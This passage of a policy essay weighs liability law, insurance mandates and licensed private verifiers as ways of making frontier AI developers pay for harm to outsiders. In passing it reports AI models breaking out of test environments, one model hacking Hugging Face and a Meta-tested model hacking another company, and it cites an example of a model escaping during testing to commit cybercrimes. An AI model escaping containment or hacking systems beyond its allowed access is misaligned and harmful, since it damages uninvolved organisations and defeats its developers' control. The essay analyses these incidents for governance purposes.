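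Hugging Face's agency could collect only if OpenAI's agency stood aside, as Dawn Defense does in Friedman's story of the stolen television.

The hybrid version needs less preparation because a victim can sue without any prior agreement. The threat of a lawsuit also weakens Friedman's reason why a defendant would refuse arbitration. The careless driver can only lose by agreeing to arbitration if nobody can otherwise hold him liable, but a company that expects a lawsuit may well prefer a quicker and more private ruling. OpenAI and Hugging Face could therefore have picked an arbitrator after the break-in, with no earlier contract.

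OpenAI's legal risk is unclear. Cohen and colleagues explain that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets people sue for losses from a break-in, but no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system broke in. California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, but allows other defences, including that the company's conduct didn't lead to the injury. Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI failed to guard against a foreseeable harm. That should get easier as more such incidents occur.

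A right to sue also has little effect if the victim would rather not use it. Delangue may have good reasons for wanting OpenAI's cooperation more than its money, but his choice means OpenAI doesn't pay for the damage. In the hybrid version, a regulator or a non-profit can at least try to intervene. In the pure version, the claim would belong to Hugging Face and its agency, and if they dropped it, it isn't clear that anyone else would have standing to bring it.

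### Whether contracts can protect strangers

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks people worried about AI safety underrate contracts. He argues that contracts can help with some kinds of harm to third parties, and that denying this ignores a thousand years of history. He accepts that contracts don't deal with catastrophes and may not deal with some injuries to strangers, which he suspects are relatively rare.

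Ball is right that a contract can protect people who never signed it. A developer can forbid its customers to use a model for hacking and cut off those who do. Its cloud provider can insist on the right to shut down a runaway test, and its insurer can require precautions as a condition of coverage. A developer's contracts with its contractors can also protect outsiders. Meta told the Independent Tribune that one of its models got internet access during testing because of a mistake by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for it. The model then hacked another company. If Meta's contract made Irregular pay for such mistakes, Irregular would have a reason to check its settings more carefully, which would protect companies that had never heard of Irregular.

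But Meta and Irregular need a reason to write that clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra checks cost $200,000 a year and prevent $1 million of harm to outsiders. Meta would save money by paying for the checks if the outsiders could make it pay for the harm, but otherwise the checks would only add to its costs. Contracts are good at passing liability to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but they don't create that liability. In the hybrid version it comes from public law, and in the pure version it would have to come from the agreement between agencies.

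OpenAI was running its own models in its own test when they broke into Hugging Face, so there was no customer whose contract could have forbidden the hacking. A cloud provider or an insurer might have required better isolation if it had foreseen the risk.

A developer could go further and publish a standing offer to arbitrate with anyone its models harm. A victim would accept the offer by filing a claim, so no earlier contract between them would be needed. If victims could still sue in public courts, the offer could only add to their options. Without public courts, a victim would have to accept the developer's choice of arbitrator and rules, and trust the developer to pay.

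Strangers have no say in these arrangements, and rules written to protect them can fit them badly. When Hugging Face began investigating the break-in, it sent records of the attack to leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. It complained that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked its own work, though it added that this was no argument against safeguards. An agency bargaining for companies like Hugging Face could have asked for an exception for victims of an attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for defenders only after the break-in.

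## Insurers as safety regulators

A liability insurance policy can protect people who never signed it. If a developer's carelessness lets its AI agents wreck a hospital's computers, the developer's insurer may have to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore wants the developer to be more careful, and it can often influence how careful the developer is.

This works only if the developer is liable to the hospital. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. In its 2025 comments on the draft, the Institute for Law & AI replied that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring.

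### How an insurer reduces harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's models cause outsiders an average of $10 million in harm a year, and that the developer is liable for all of it. Isolating its tests better would cost $2 million a year and cut the harm to $5 million. A developer without insurance would pay for the isolation, because spending $2 million would save it $5 million.

Now the developer buys a policy that covers all the harm for a fixed premium of about $10 million. It pays the same premium with or without the isolation, so it skips the isolation to save $2 million, which doubles the harm. People take less care when somebody else pays for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard.

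An insurer that can check the isolation can fix this problem. It expects to pay out $5 million less with the isolation in place, so it can cut the premium by up to $5 million. The developer will accept any cut above $2 million. A cut of $3.5 million would leave each of them $1.5 million better off.

The bargain can fail if the policy covers too little. Suppose the isolation would save the insurer only $1 million because the policy has exclusions and a low limit. The insurer won't cut the premium by more than that. The developer would still pay for the isolation if it expected to owe the other $4 million itself. But if it would be bankrupt by the time the victims claimed, or if they had no way to make it pay, it would be spending $2 million to save $1 million, so it would go without the isolation.

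An insurer has to know roughly what a precaution is worth to set a discount for it, but can know less and still require it as a condition of cover. For example, cyber insurers, which cover businesses against hacking, often require multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone as well as a password. They don't have to work out what this precaution is worth at each company.

Insurers also watch their customers. American Nuclear Insurers has engineers on its staff who inspect power plants, and a bad inspection can raise a plant's premium. Some car insurers track driving electronically. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an American study in which the drivers who chose tracking were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer still. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance,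 though the company didn't fund the paper.)

With a deductible, the customer pays the first part of each loss and so still has a financial reason to be careful. After an accident, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms.

Some insurers also pay for research. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) explains why insurers sometimes provide public goods that their customers would not. In Trout's example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house isn't paid for protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street has fewer claims to pay when fires don't spread.

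An insurer can also refuse to cover somebody. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this worked against Iran's oil exports. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships, so shipowners stopped taking the oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. Refusing insurance was powerful there because the ports enforced it, but nothing comparable stops an uninsured developer from training a model.

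The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for leaving safety regulation to insurers in a 2012 paper. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they argue that government regulators are on average no better than insurers at getting the information needed to regulate behaviour, and that regulators don't earn more by doing the job well. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

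### When insurance lowers harm and when it raises it

In the example, even a well-informed insurer only restored a precaution the developer would have taken without insurance. Trout accepts that this is the normal result when a company's incentives are sound. He argues that insurance can reduce harm below what it would be without insurance only if something was already making the company too careless. He therefore looks for such distortions before asking whether insurers would correct them.

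The best-known distortion arises when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages it may owe. A company with $1 billion has no more to lose from a $20 billion accident than from a $1 billion one. If it had to insure for the larger sum, its insurer would charge it for losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. It won't buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

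Competing companies also do too little safety research, because it costs a lot up front and rivals can copy the results. A company racing for customers may get a better return from spending on other things. Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt every American nuclear operator, but no single operator had reason to spend as much on preventing it as prevention was worth to all of them.

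Trout adds several reasons why companies neglect disasters in particular. Managers who expect to move on in a few years gain little by preventing an accident that may be decades away. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident. A company that is close to bankruptcy may skimp on safety to survive, and one that expects a government rescue has less to fear.

These problems are worst for rare and very costly accidents that hurt outsiders. If a product hurts its own buyers, the company loses sales, and if small accidents happen every week, it soon learns what they cost. Trout thinks insurers can add little in those cases.

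Where there is something to correct, how much an insurer does about it depends largely on the customer's size. It is worth studying one large company closely, but not ten thousand small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

Insurers also handle some risks badly. Asbestos disease appeared decades after people breathed the dust, when the company responsible might no longer exist. Other risks keep changing, as when criminals adopt new methods or a technology develops quickly. Insurers do worst with dangers that nobody has thought of. American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge until the attacks of September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Trout finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well, even with very little data, once they know they are covering them.

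A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by preventing successful lawsuits. If lawyers are cheaper than safeguards, it will pay for lawyers. Trout considers this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. He thinks strict liability makes it less likely, because the lawyers have less to argue about.

Mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, have the best record as safety regulators. The customers monitor each other, and the savings from fewer accidents go back to them. Specialist insurers also do well because they know the industry. General insurers in a crowded market do worse. If one of them teaches a customer to be safer, a rival that didn't pay for the teaching can offer that customer a lower premium. A monopoly insurer doesn't have this problem because it has no rivals.

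However, a negligence rule can cancel out the benefit of a monopoly. Courts tend to judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. If a monopoly insurer helped some customers exceed the industry standard, the standard might rise and make its other customers easier to sue, so the insurer might prefer to keep the standard where it is. Friedman expects protection agencies to start from existing American law. If they did, insurers in the pure version could easily begin under the liability rule that suits them least.

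Studies of pollution insurance roughly fit Trout's account. Insurance for frequent, small discharges seems to have increased pollution in some cases and reduced it slightly in others. Insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI but won't do it by default. He finds that the field has the race for customers, the neglected research, the shared reputation and the overconfident founders. He expects the largest gains from insuring catastrophes that hurt outsiders. One of his examples, from 2025, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

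He worried less about whether the biggest developers could pay. He assumed that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company, and judged from mid-2025 figures that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. He thought most start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI.

Trout thinks that government would have to require the insurance and that a careless requirement would achieve almost nothing. If every AI company had to carry $100 million of cover against all sorts of harm, insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

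His own mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and cover from a captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, wouldn't count. He doubts that existing insurers would sell so much, so he wants the developers to form a mutual insurer. The government would threaten that, if they don't, it will make the insurance industry set up a joint company, which would charge them more.

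### Boilers, cars and hackers

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer that opened in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) credits insurers with building the inspection regimes behind boiler safety but gives no figures. Over the same decades, boiler design improved and states passed boiler laws, so it is hard to say how many explosions the inspectors prevented.

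The early boiler insurance business looks a lot like Friedman's model, because factory owners bought the policies without a government requiring them to. But an exploding boiler wrecked its owner's factory, so the owner had good reason to want an inspector. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers may do no damage to its developer.

In 1959, car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Trout says the insurers behind it hold about 80% of the market, so they can share the cost and collect most of the savings from safer cars. Insurers tested cars this way long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Trout says only that insurers contributed, which is fair, since roads, medicine and traffic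 law were changing too.

Insurers can make cars safer, but car insurance has probably also caused some accidents by making drivers more careless. Trout cites a study by the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of this moral hazard among insured drivers.

Weil points out that the institute rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who don't choose which cars people drive. This is an encouraging sign that insurers could also protect bystanders from harm by AI. But insurers care about pedestrians because the law makes drivers pay for injuring them.

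Insurers' role in workplace safety also depended on law. In the 1910s American states made employers liable for workers' injuries, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as machinery and safety practices improved.

Cyber insurance is the closest case to AI, and a much less successful one. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, then reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did very little for security.

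They blame a shortage of information. Companies hid many break-ins, and hackers changed tactics, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. In the earlier example, the developer would pay for the isolation and get no discount.

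Some insurers may have made cybersecurity worse. Trout concedes that after a break-in, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent another break-in. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff have also argued that insurers helped finance ransomware gangs by routinely reimbursing customers who paid ransoms.

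Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, have made a broader case against regulation by insurance. Such sceptics say that insurers mostly fix a problem that insurance created. Abraham and Schwarcz even argue that a deductible is just a part of the loss that nobody has insured, so it can't count as something insurers do to reduce harm. Trout replies that a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests. His main answer is that the sceptics assume a company would have been careful without insurance, and he doesn't think frontier developers would be.

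The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success in cyber insurance. Trout points to the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, which they usually aim to keep between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. This is good evidence that they were charging enough, but not that their customers were any harder to hack. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent.

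Insurers' later behaviour is better evidence for Trout's view. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have come to agree on a few defences that every customer must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

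He also argues that a crude premium can do some good. If the premium rises as a developer deploys its models more widely, the developer has a reason to deploy less, which would slow the whole industry a little. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so the premium would give neither a reason to take more care.

Frontier AI changes at least as fast as hacking does, which supports the sceptics. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas cyber insurers have an enormous number of customers. An insurer with billions at stake could afford to keep engineers at each developer, as nuclear insurers do at power plants.

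### Who will insure AI

Most insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI risks. Companies bought their ordinary liability policies before anybody was thinking about generative AI, so the policies don't mention it and generally cover losses from it. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026.

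CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among the companies seeking them. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests from the subsidiaries of large insurers. W.R. Berkley's wording would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone might void the cover. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG says it has no current plans to. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed it was drafting another exclusion for AI agents.

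Until those exclusions reach policies, insurers are unintentionally covering a good deal of AI risk. An AIUC report in July, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies whose prices didn't reflect it. Companies with such policies get no discount for AI safeguards.

CSIS gives several reasons for the retreat. Insurers have little idea what a typical claim looks like. An AI system's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A flaw in one popular model could also hit thousands of customers at once, so insurers can't rely on their usual method of spreading risk among people whose accidents are unrelated. Finally, insurers can't examine what they are covering. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted users because of its hacking ability,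 and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained that underwriters therefore couldn't evaluate it.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees an accuracy target with the customer and pays if the system misses it. In one case, Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. Armilla AI sells up to $25 million of cover for errors and poor performance, and AIUC sells up to $50 million. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, covers businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. In June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy.

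These insurers' requirements vary a lot. Beazley's underwriters ask how a company governs its AI and won't offer cover without answers. AXA XL extends its cyber policy to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Insurers find it easier to check training data and testing when the customer controls the model. This should make frontier developers easier to inspect than most of their own customers, though the sums involved are much larger.

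Those sums are well beyond what developers can buy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of the copyright settlement that Anthropic is paying out of its own funds. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, or $18 million to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. A typical cyber policy costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

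Developers therefore carry most of the risk themselves or pass it on. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, for some of their online risks since the 2010s. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting them up. A captive spreads the cost over time, but its managers answer to the company they are supposed to check. Developers also limit their liability to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap it at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims.

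CSIS calls this regulation by withdrawal and fears that it will slow AI adoption. The pressure seems to fall mainly on businesses that use AI, because their customers often demand proof of insurance. Frontier developers have kept training models with very little insurance, so the pressure is misdirected if the aim is to make those models safer.

### Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require AI developers to carry insurance. He is responding to proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would certify developers under a government licence. Developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier, so the verifier would have a reason to be lenient. Weil wants insurers to do the checking because they would pay for accidents caused by developers they had cleared, and would lose customers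 if they exaggerated the danger. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in its early decades, as a precedent.

Insurers could hire the same experts as any other verifier. They could make cover conditional on the developer fixing a fault, and would keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran. Unlike some of the IVO proposals, Weil's plan does not protect developers from lawsuits in return for passing the check.

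Government would still set the minimum cover, license insurers, and make sure they had enough money and treated customers properly. Weil says none of this requires officials to judge whether a model is safe. He may be a little optimistic about the minimum, since it is hard to set sensibly without some idea of how much harm a developer could do.

He accepts that insurance won't deal with the most extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in one has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep some direct public oversight for those risks. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, would also make a catastrophe less likely.

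Weil argues that insurers can price AI risk despite its novelty, because they have never waited for complete data. They insured satellites before any record of satellite losses existed, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. They could base a developer's premium on the computing power it uses for training, the results of safety tests and how widely it deploys its models. They would charge more when they had less evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by sharing more information.

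His answer on the pace of AI is that insurers write commercial policies a year at a time and would cover the developer rather than a particular model. A major new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. Smaller updates would fall under the existing policy.

Schwarcz and Wolff would presumably reply that computing power and deployment measure size, like the revenue figures cyber insurers use. An insurer could learn more about how careful a company is from safety tests, if it had people able to interpret them. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have government directly require audits, tests and reports of harm. They agree with Trout that insurers need much better data on AI incidents and probably won't collect enough of it unless public policy pushes them to.

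Weil's claim that lenient insurers bear the resulting losses also needs qualifying. Trout describes insurers that underprice a new kind of cover to win customers and collect data, and underwriters who write cheap policies and leave the losses to their successors. Car accident claims expose underpricing within months, but an insurer that charges too little to cover a once-in-fifty-years accident can look well run for a long time. Weil's incentive should therefore work best for harms that happen fairly often.

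The supply of insurance could be the biggest practical difficulty. If the law required $2 billion of cover today, a developer might find no insurer willing to sell it. Weil says that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is a good answer when the premium is high because insurers have judged the developer dangerous, but it is less persuasive when insurers refuse everyone because they can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones.

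Weil thinks the political obstacles are manageable. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. He says Congress could add an insurance requirement by amending it.

### How far a mandate departs from Friedman

In Friedman's model, people buy insurance and protection because they think it is worth the price. Weil's plan is a hybrid of private insurance and state enforcement, since it needs a legislature to require the insurance and a state to stop developers who don't have it.

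The pure version could still include a similar requirement. A victim who wins a ruling against a bankrupt developer collects nothing, so the agencies representing bystanders might insist that developers carry insurance before agreeing on a court with the developers' agency. They would have to bargain for this, as they would for strict liability, and might have to pay for it. If the insurance prevented more harm than it cost, Friedman's reasoning suggests that the agencies would tend to agree to it. This is an inference from his model, not his own proposal, and the requirement would bind only developers whose agencies had accepted it. Friedman also does not expect insurers to provide every kind of protection, since he rejects the idea that they would pay for national defence.

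Trout's plan is further from Friedman's model than Weil's is. Weil wants insurers to compete for developers' business, whereas Trout expects his mandate to produce a single insurer and thinks this would be an advantage. Friedman's model relies on customers being able to leave a bad firm. A developer that thought Trout's insurer was charging too much couldn't switch to another, and the bystanders wouldn't be its customers.

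A mutual that developers formed voluntarily would fit the pure version much better, and without a state there would be no competition law to prevent it. Trout notes that American nuclear operators set up an effective mutual only after Three Mile Island, which suggests that AI developers might also be slow to form one.

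## Competing certifiers and who pays them

A developer covered by Trout's single insurer couldn't switch to another. Several American proposals would instead let developers choose among competing IVOs, which are licensed verifiers. Weil would rather have insurers do the verifying.

Competition doesn't always raise standards. It depends on whether the party that chooses the certifier also bears the harm when the certifier gets it wrong. In Friedman's model, customers live under the rules their protection agency obtains, so a bad choice hurts them. But a developer that picks a certifier is often deciding how carefully someone will check a danger to other people.

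### Choosing a certifier for other people's risks

In another example with invented figures, a strict certifier's requirements cost a developer $8 million a year and a lenient certifier's cost $1 million. The strict requirements prevent $20 million more harm than the lenient ones.

If all of that harm would fall on the developer's customers, and they know it, they will pay up to $20 million more for a model with the strict certificate. The developer will spend the extra $7 million, and the lenient certifier will have to improve or close. But if strangers would suffer $18 million of the harm, customers will pay only $2 million more. The developer then does better with the lenient certifier, and the strict one loses business. If the strangers could make the developer pay for the $18 million of harm they suffer, it would switch back to the strict certifier.

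In Friedman's model, an arbitration agency needs the consent of both sides' protection agencies, so a court that always ruled for burglars would get no business from agencies whose customers want protection from burglary. AI safety certification lacks this safeguard against bias because a certifier only has to satisfy the developer.

In the pure version, the bystanders' agencies could try to fix this by demanding a say in who certifies a developer, much as they might demand that it carry insurance. This is again an inference, since Friedman doesn't discuss AI certifiers.

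### The case for licensed verifiers

The main argument for private verifiers is that governments don't know enough to do the work themselves. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that officials can buy a car and crash-test it, but can't build their own frontier model to experiment on. Most knowledge about these models stays inside the companies that make them. AI also has nothing comparable to the established science of clinical trials that drug companies can rely on.

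Governments have left many of the details to industry. The European Union's AI Act relies on private standards bodies to specify what a risk-management system must contain. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, required some developers to report the results of their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It didn't specify which tests to run. Hadfield objects that private companies have ended up deciding how much risk everyone else should accept.

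Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets. The government would set the required outcomes and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it.

One result might be that a model makes it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would design the tests, run them on their customers' models and require changes. Officials would check whether the private regulators achieved that result. Hadfield thinks this is easier than regulating the developers directly, just as counting a driverless car's accidents is easier than specifying how its software should steer. She also expects a market to attract investment in better tests, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

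Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version inspired by Hadfield and Clark's. A public commission would license private bodies, and each would publish safety standards and audit its developers once a year. In return, a certified developer could no longer be sued in tort (the law of wrongful injuries) by people harmed when somebody misused its models.

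Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the spring's owner were liable for everything the drinkers did afterward, nobody would sell the water for long. Ball adds that lawsuits would let judges and juries with no expertise write the first rules for AI, and that by most estimates only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

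The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company can do little about fraud without listening to calls, while a developer can train its model to refuse and can watch for suspicious requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the jobs that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. The developer therefore has partial control over misuse, and control is the usual reason for making somebody liable.

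His shield also removes the reason the developer in the example had for choosing the strict certifier. Weil argues that a developer facing lawsuits will look for any cheap way to reduce harm, while a shielded developer only has to meet the shield's conditions.

Ball replies, in effect, that developers should be free to compare the two systems, so that certifiers compete with each other and certification as a whole competes with ordinary liability. But developers' choices would reflect their own costs rather than the safety of third parties. A developer that expected to pay $30 million a year in misuse claims would opt in to any certificate that cost it less, even if the threat of lawsuits would have protected third parties better.

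### Keeping the verifiers strict

Both proposals include safeguards against lenient verifiers. Ball would license only bodies that had shown technical competence and independence from the industry, and the commission would audit and re-license them periodically. Since many experts would come from AI companies, he suggests they might have to sell their stock. People who had recently worked in the industry could be barred from the verifiers' boards, and the law could limit what fraction of the staff they make up.

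A developer would lose its shield if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Its certifier could also take the shield away if the developer broke its standards. Legislators who thought the shield too generous could limit it to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Or they could replace it with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

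Under Ball's most original safeguard, if a certifier ignored its customers' breaches, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless customers.

How well this works depends on how likely revocation is. In the earlier example, the lenient certifier saves a developer $7 million a year. Suppose the shield is worth $500 million to the developer. If the chance of losing it through revocation is 1% a year, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and the developer still chooses the lenient certifier. At 2%, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the developer chooses the strict one.

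Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so it would be unlikely. There are also so few frontier developers that revoking one certifier's licence could expose several of the largest AI companies to lawsuits on the same day, and they would presumably lobby hard against it.

Hadfield also relies on revocation. She wants several licensed regulators, so that the government can shut one down while developers still have others to use, and she wants developers to be able to move their data to another regulator easily. Both measures make the threat of revocation more believable. But the two proposals conflict here, because easier switching also means that a developer loses less by choosing a bad regulator, and so has less reason to avoid lax ones.

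Hadfield makes a good case that companies are probably no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, and may well be less likely to. Companies can influence public officials through campaign money and the prospect of a job in industry, and officials often lack the information to argue back. A private regulator that the government catches being lenient loses all its customers, and its rivals have a reason to report it.

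Hadfield accepts that everything then depends on the government catching them. Weil objects that a public body expert enough to second-guess the verifiers could do much of their work itself. This objection isn't quite fair to Hadfield where results are easy to count, as with car accidents, but it is a serious problem for biological weapons. Officials can't wait for enough attacks to compare one regulator's customers with another's, so they would have to judge the quality of the tests, which they were supposed to be unable to do.

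Hadfield's main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules. This shows that a government can supervise a private regulator in a complicated industry. But the authority has no competitors, as she notes, so it provides little evidence about how a market of private regulators would work.

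The closest thing to a formal test is a mathematical model of a regulatory market by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that do best. They warn that offering private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail, because AI companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking. Regulators then catch too few unsafe companies to make better tests worth paying for.

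Bova and colleagues propose paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Somebody would still have to discover what the regulators missed, and the result comes from a simplified model. But it is a useful warning that a market of verifiers can fail even when nobody is corrupt.

### Kettles, bonds and chimneys

Supporters of IVOs also cite Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers backed it when it opened in 1894, but manufacturers now pay it to test their electrical goods. People still trust its mark despite what seems to be the same conflict of interest.

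Weil's explanation is that the person who buys a kettle is usually the person it might electrocute. Shoppers want safe kettles, so manufacturers want a safety mark that shoppers trust. The neighbours also benefit, because preventing a fire in the buyer's home keeps it from spreading to theirs, but only because their interests happen to match the buyer's. A company that buys an AI agent benefits much less from knowing that the agent won't attack somebody else.

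Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, did worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities could shop around for the agency that would give the securities the best grade, and investors bore the losses.

Older evidence suggests that rating agencies give higher ratings when the companies issuing the bonds pay them. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied American corporate bonds from the 1970s. At first, Moody's charged issuers, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

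More competition among credit rating agencies doesn't seem to have improved their ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Other things were changing in those years, so Fitch's growth may not be the whole explanation.

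Investors were also in a better position than most potential victims of AI, because they could read a bond's rating and refuse to buy the bond if they doubted it. A hospital, for example, can't avoid being exposed to somebody else's AI agent.

The best evidence is from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, because it comes from a randomised experiment. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

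Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different way to choose and pay auditors. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants to use the new system for two years. These plants no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

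Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

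Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the gain came from choosing auditors at random and how much from paying them differently or checking their work. The experiment does show that private auditors can be fairly honest when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them.

Gujarat's system was a hybrid, because the state set the limits and could punish a plant that broke them. A purely private version could in principle copy its main features if the developers' and bystanders' agencies agreed to pay into a common fund and draw verifiers by lot. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because nobody has an instrument for measuring an AI model's danger that is comparable to the probe a technician puts in a chimney.

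### What American legislatures have done so far

No American law or bill discussed here assigns verifiers to developers at random or pays them from a common fund. The most detailed scheme is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Weil wants to amend. Its verification rules would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

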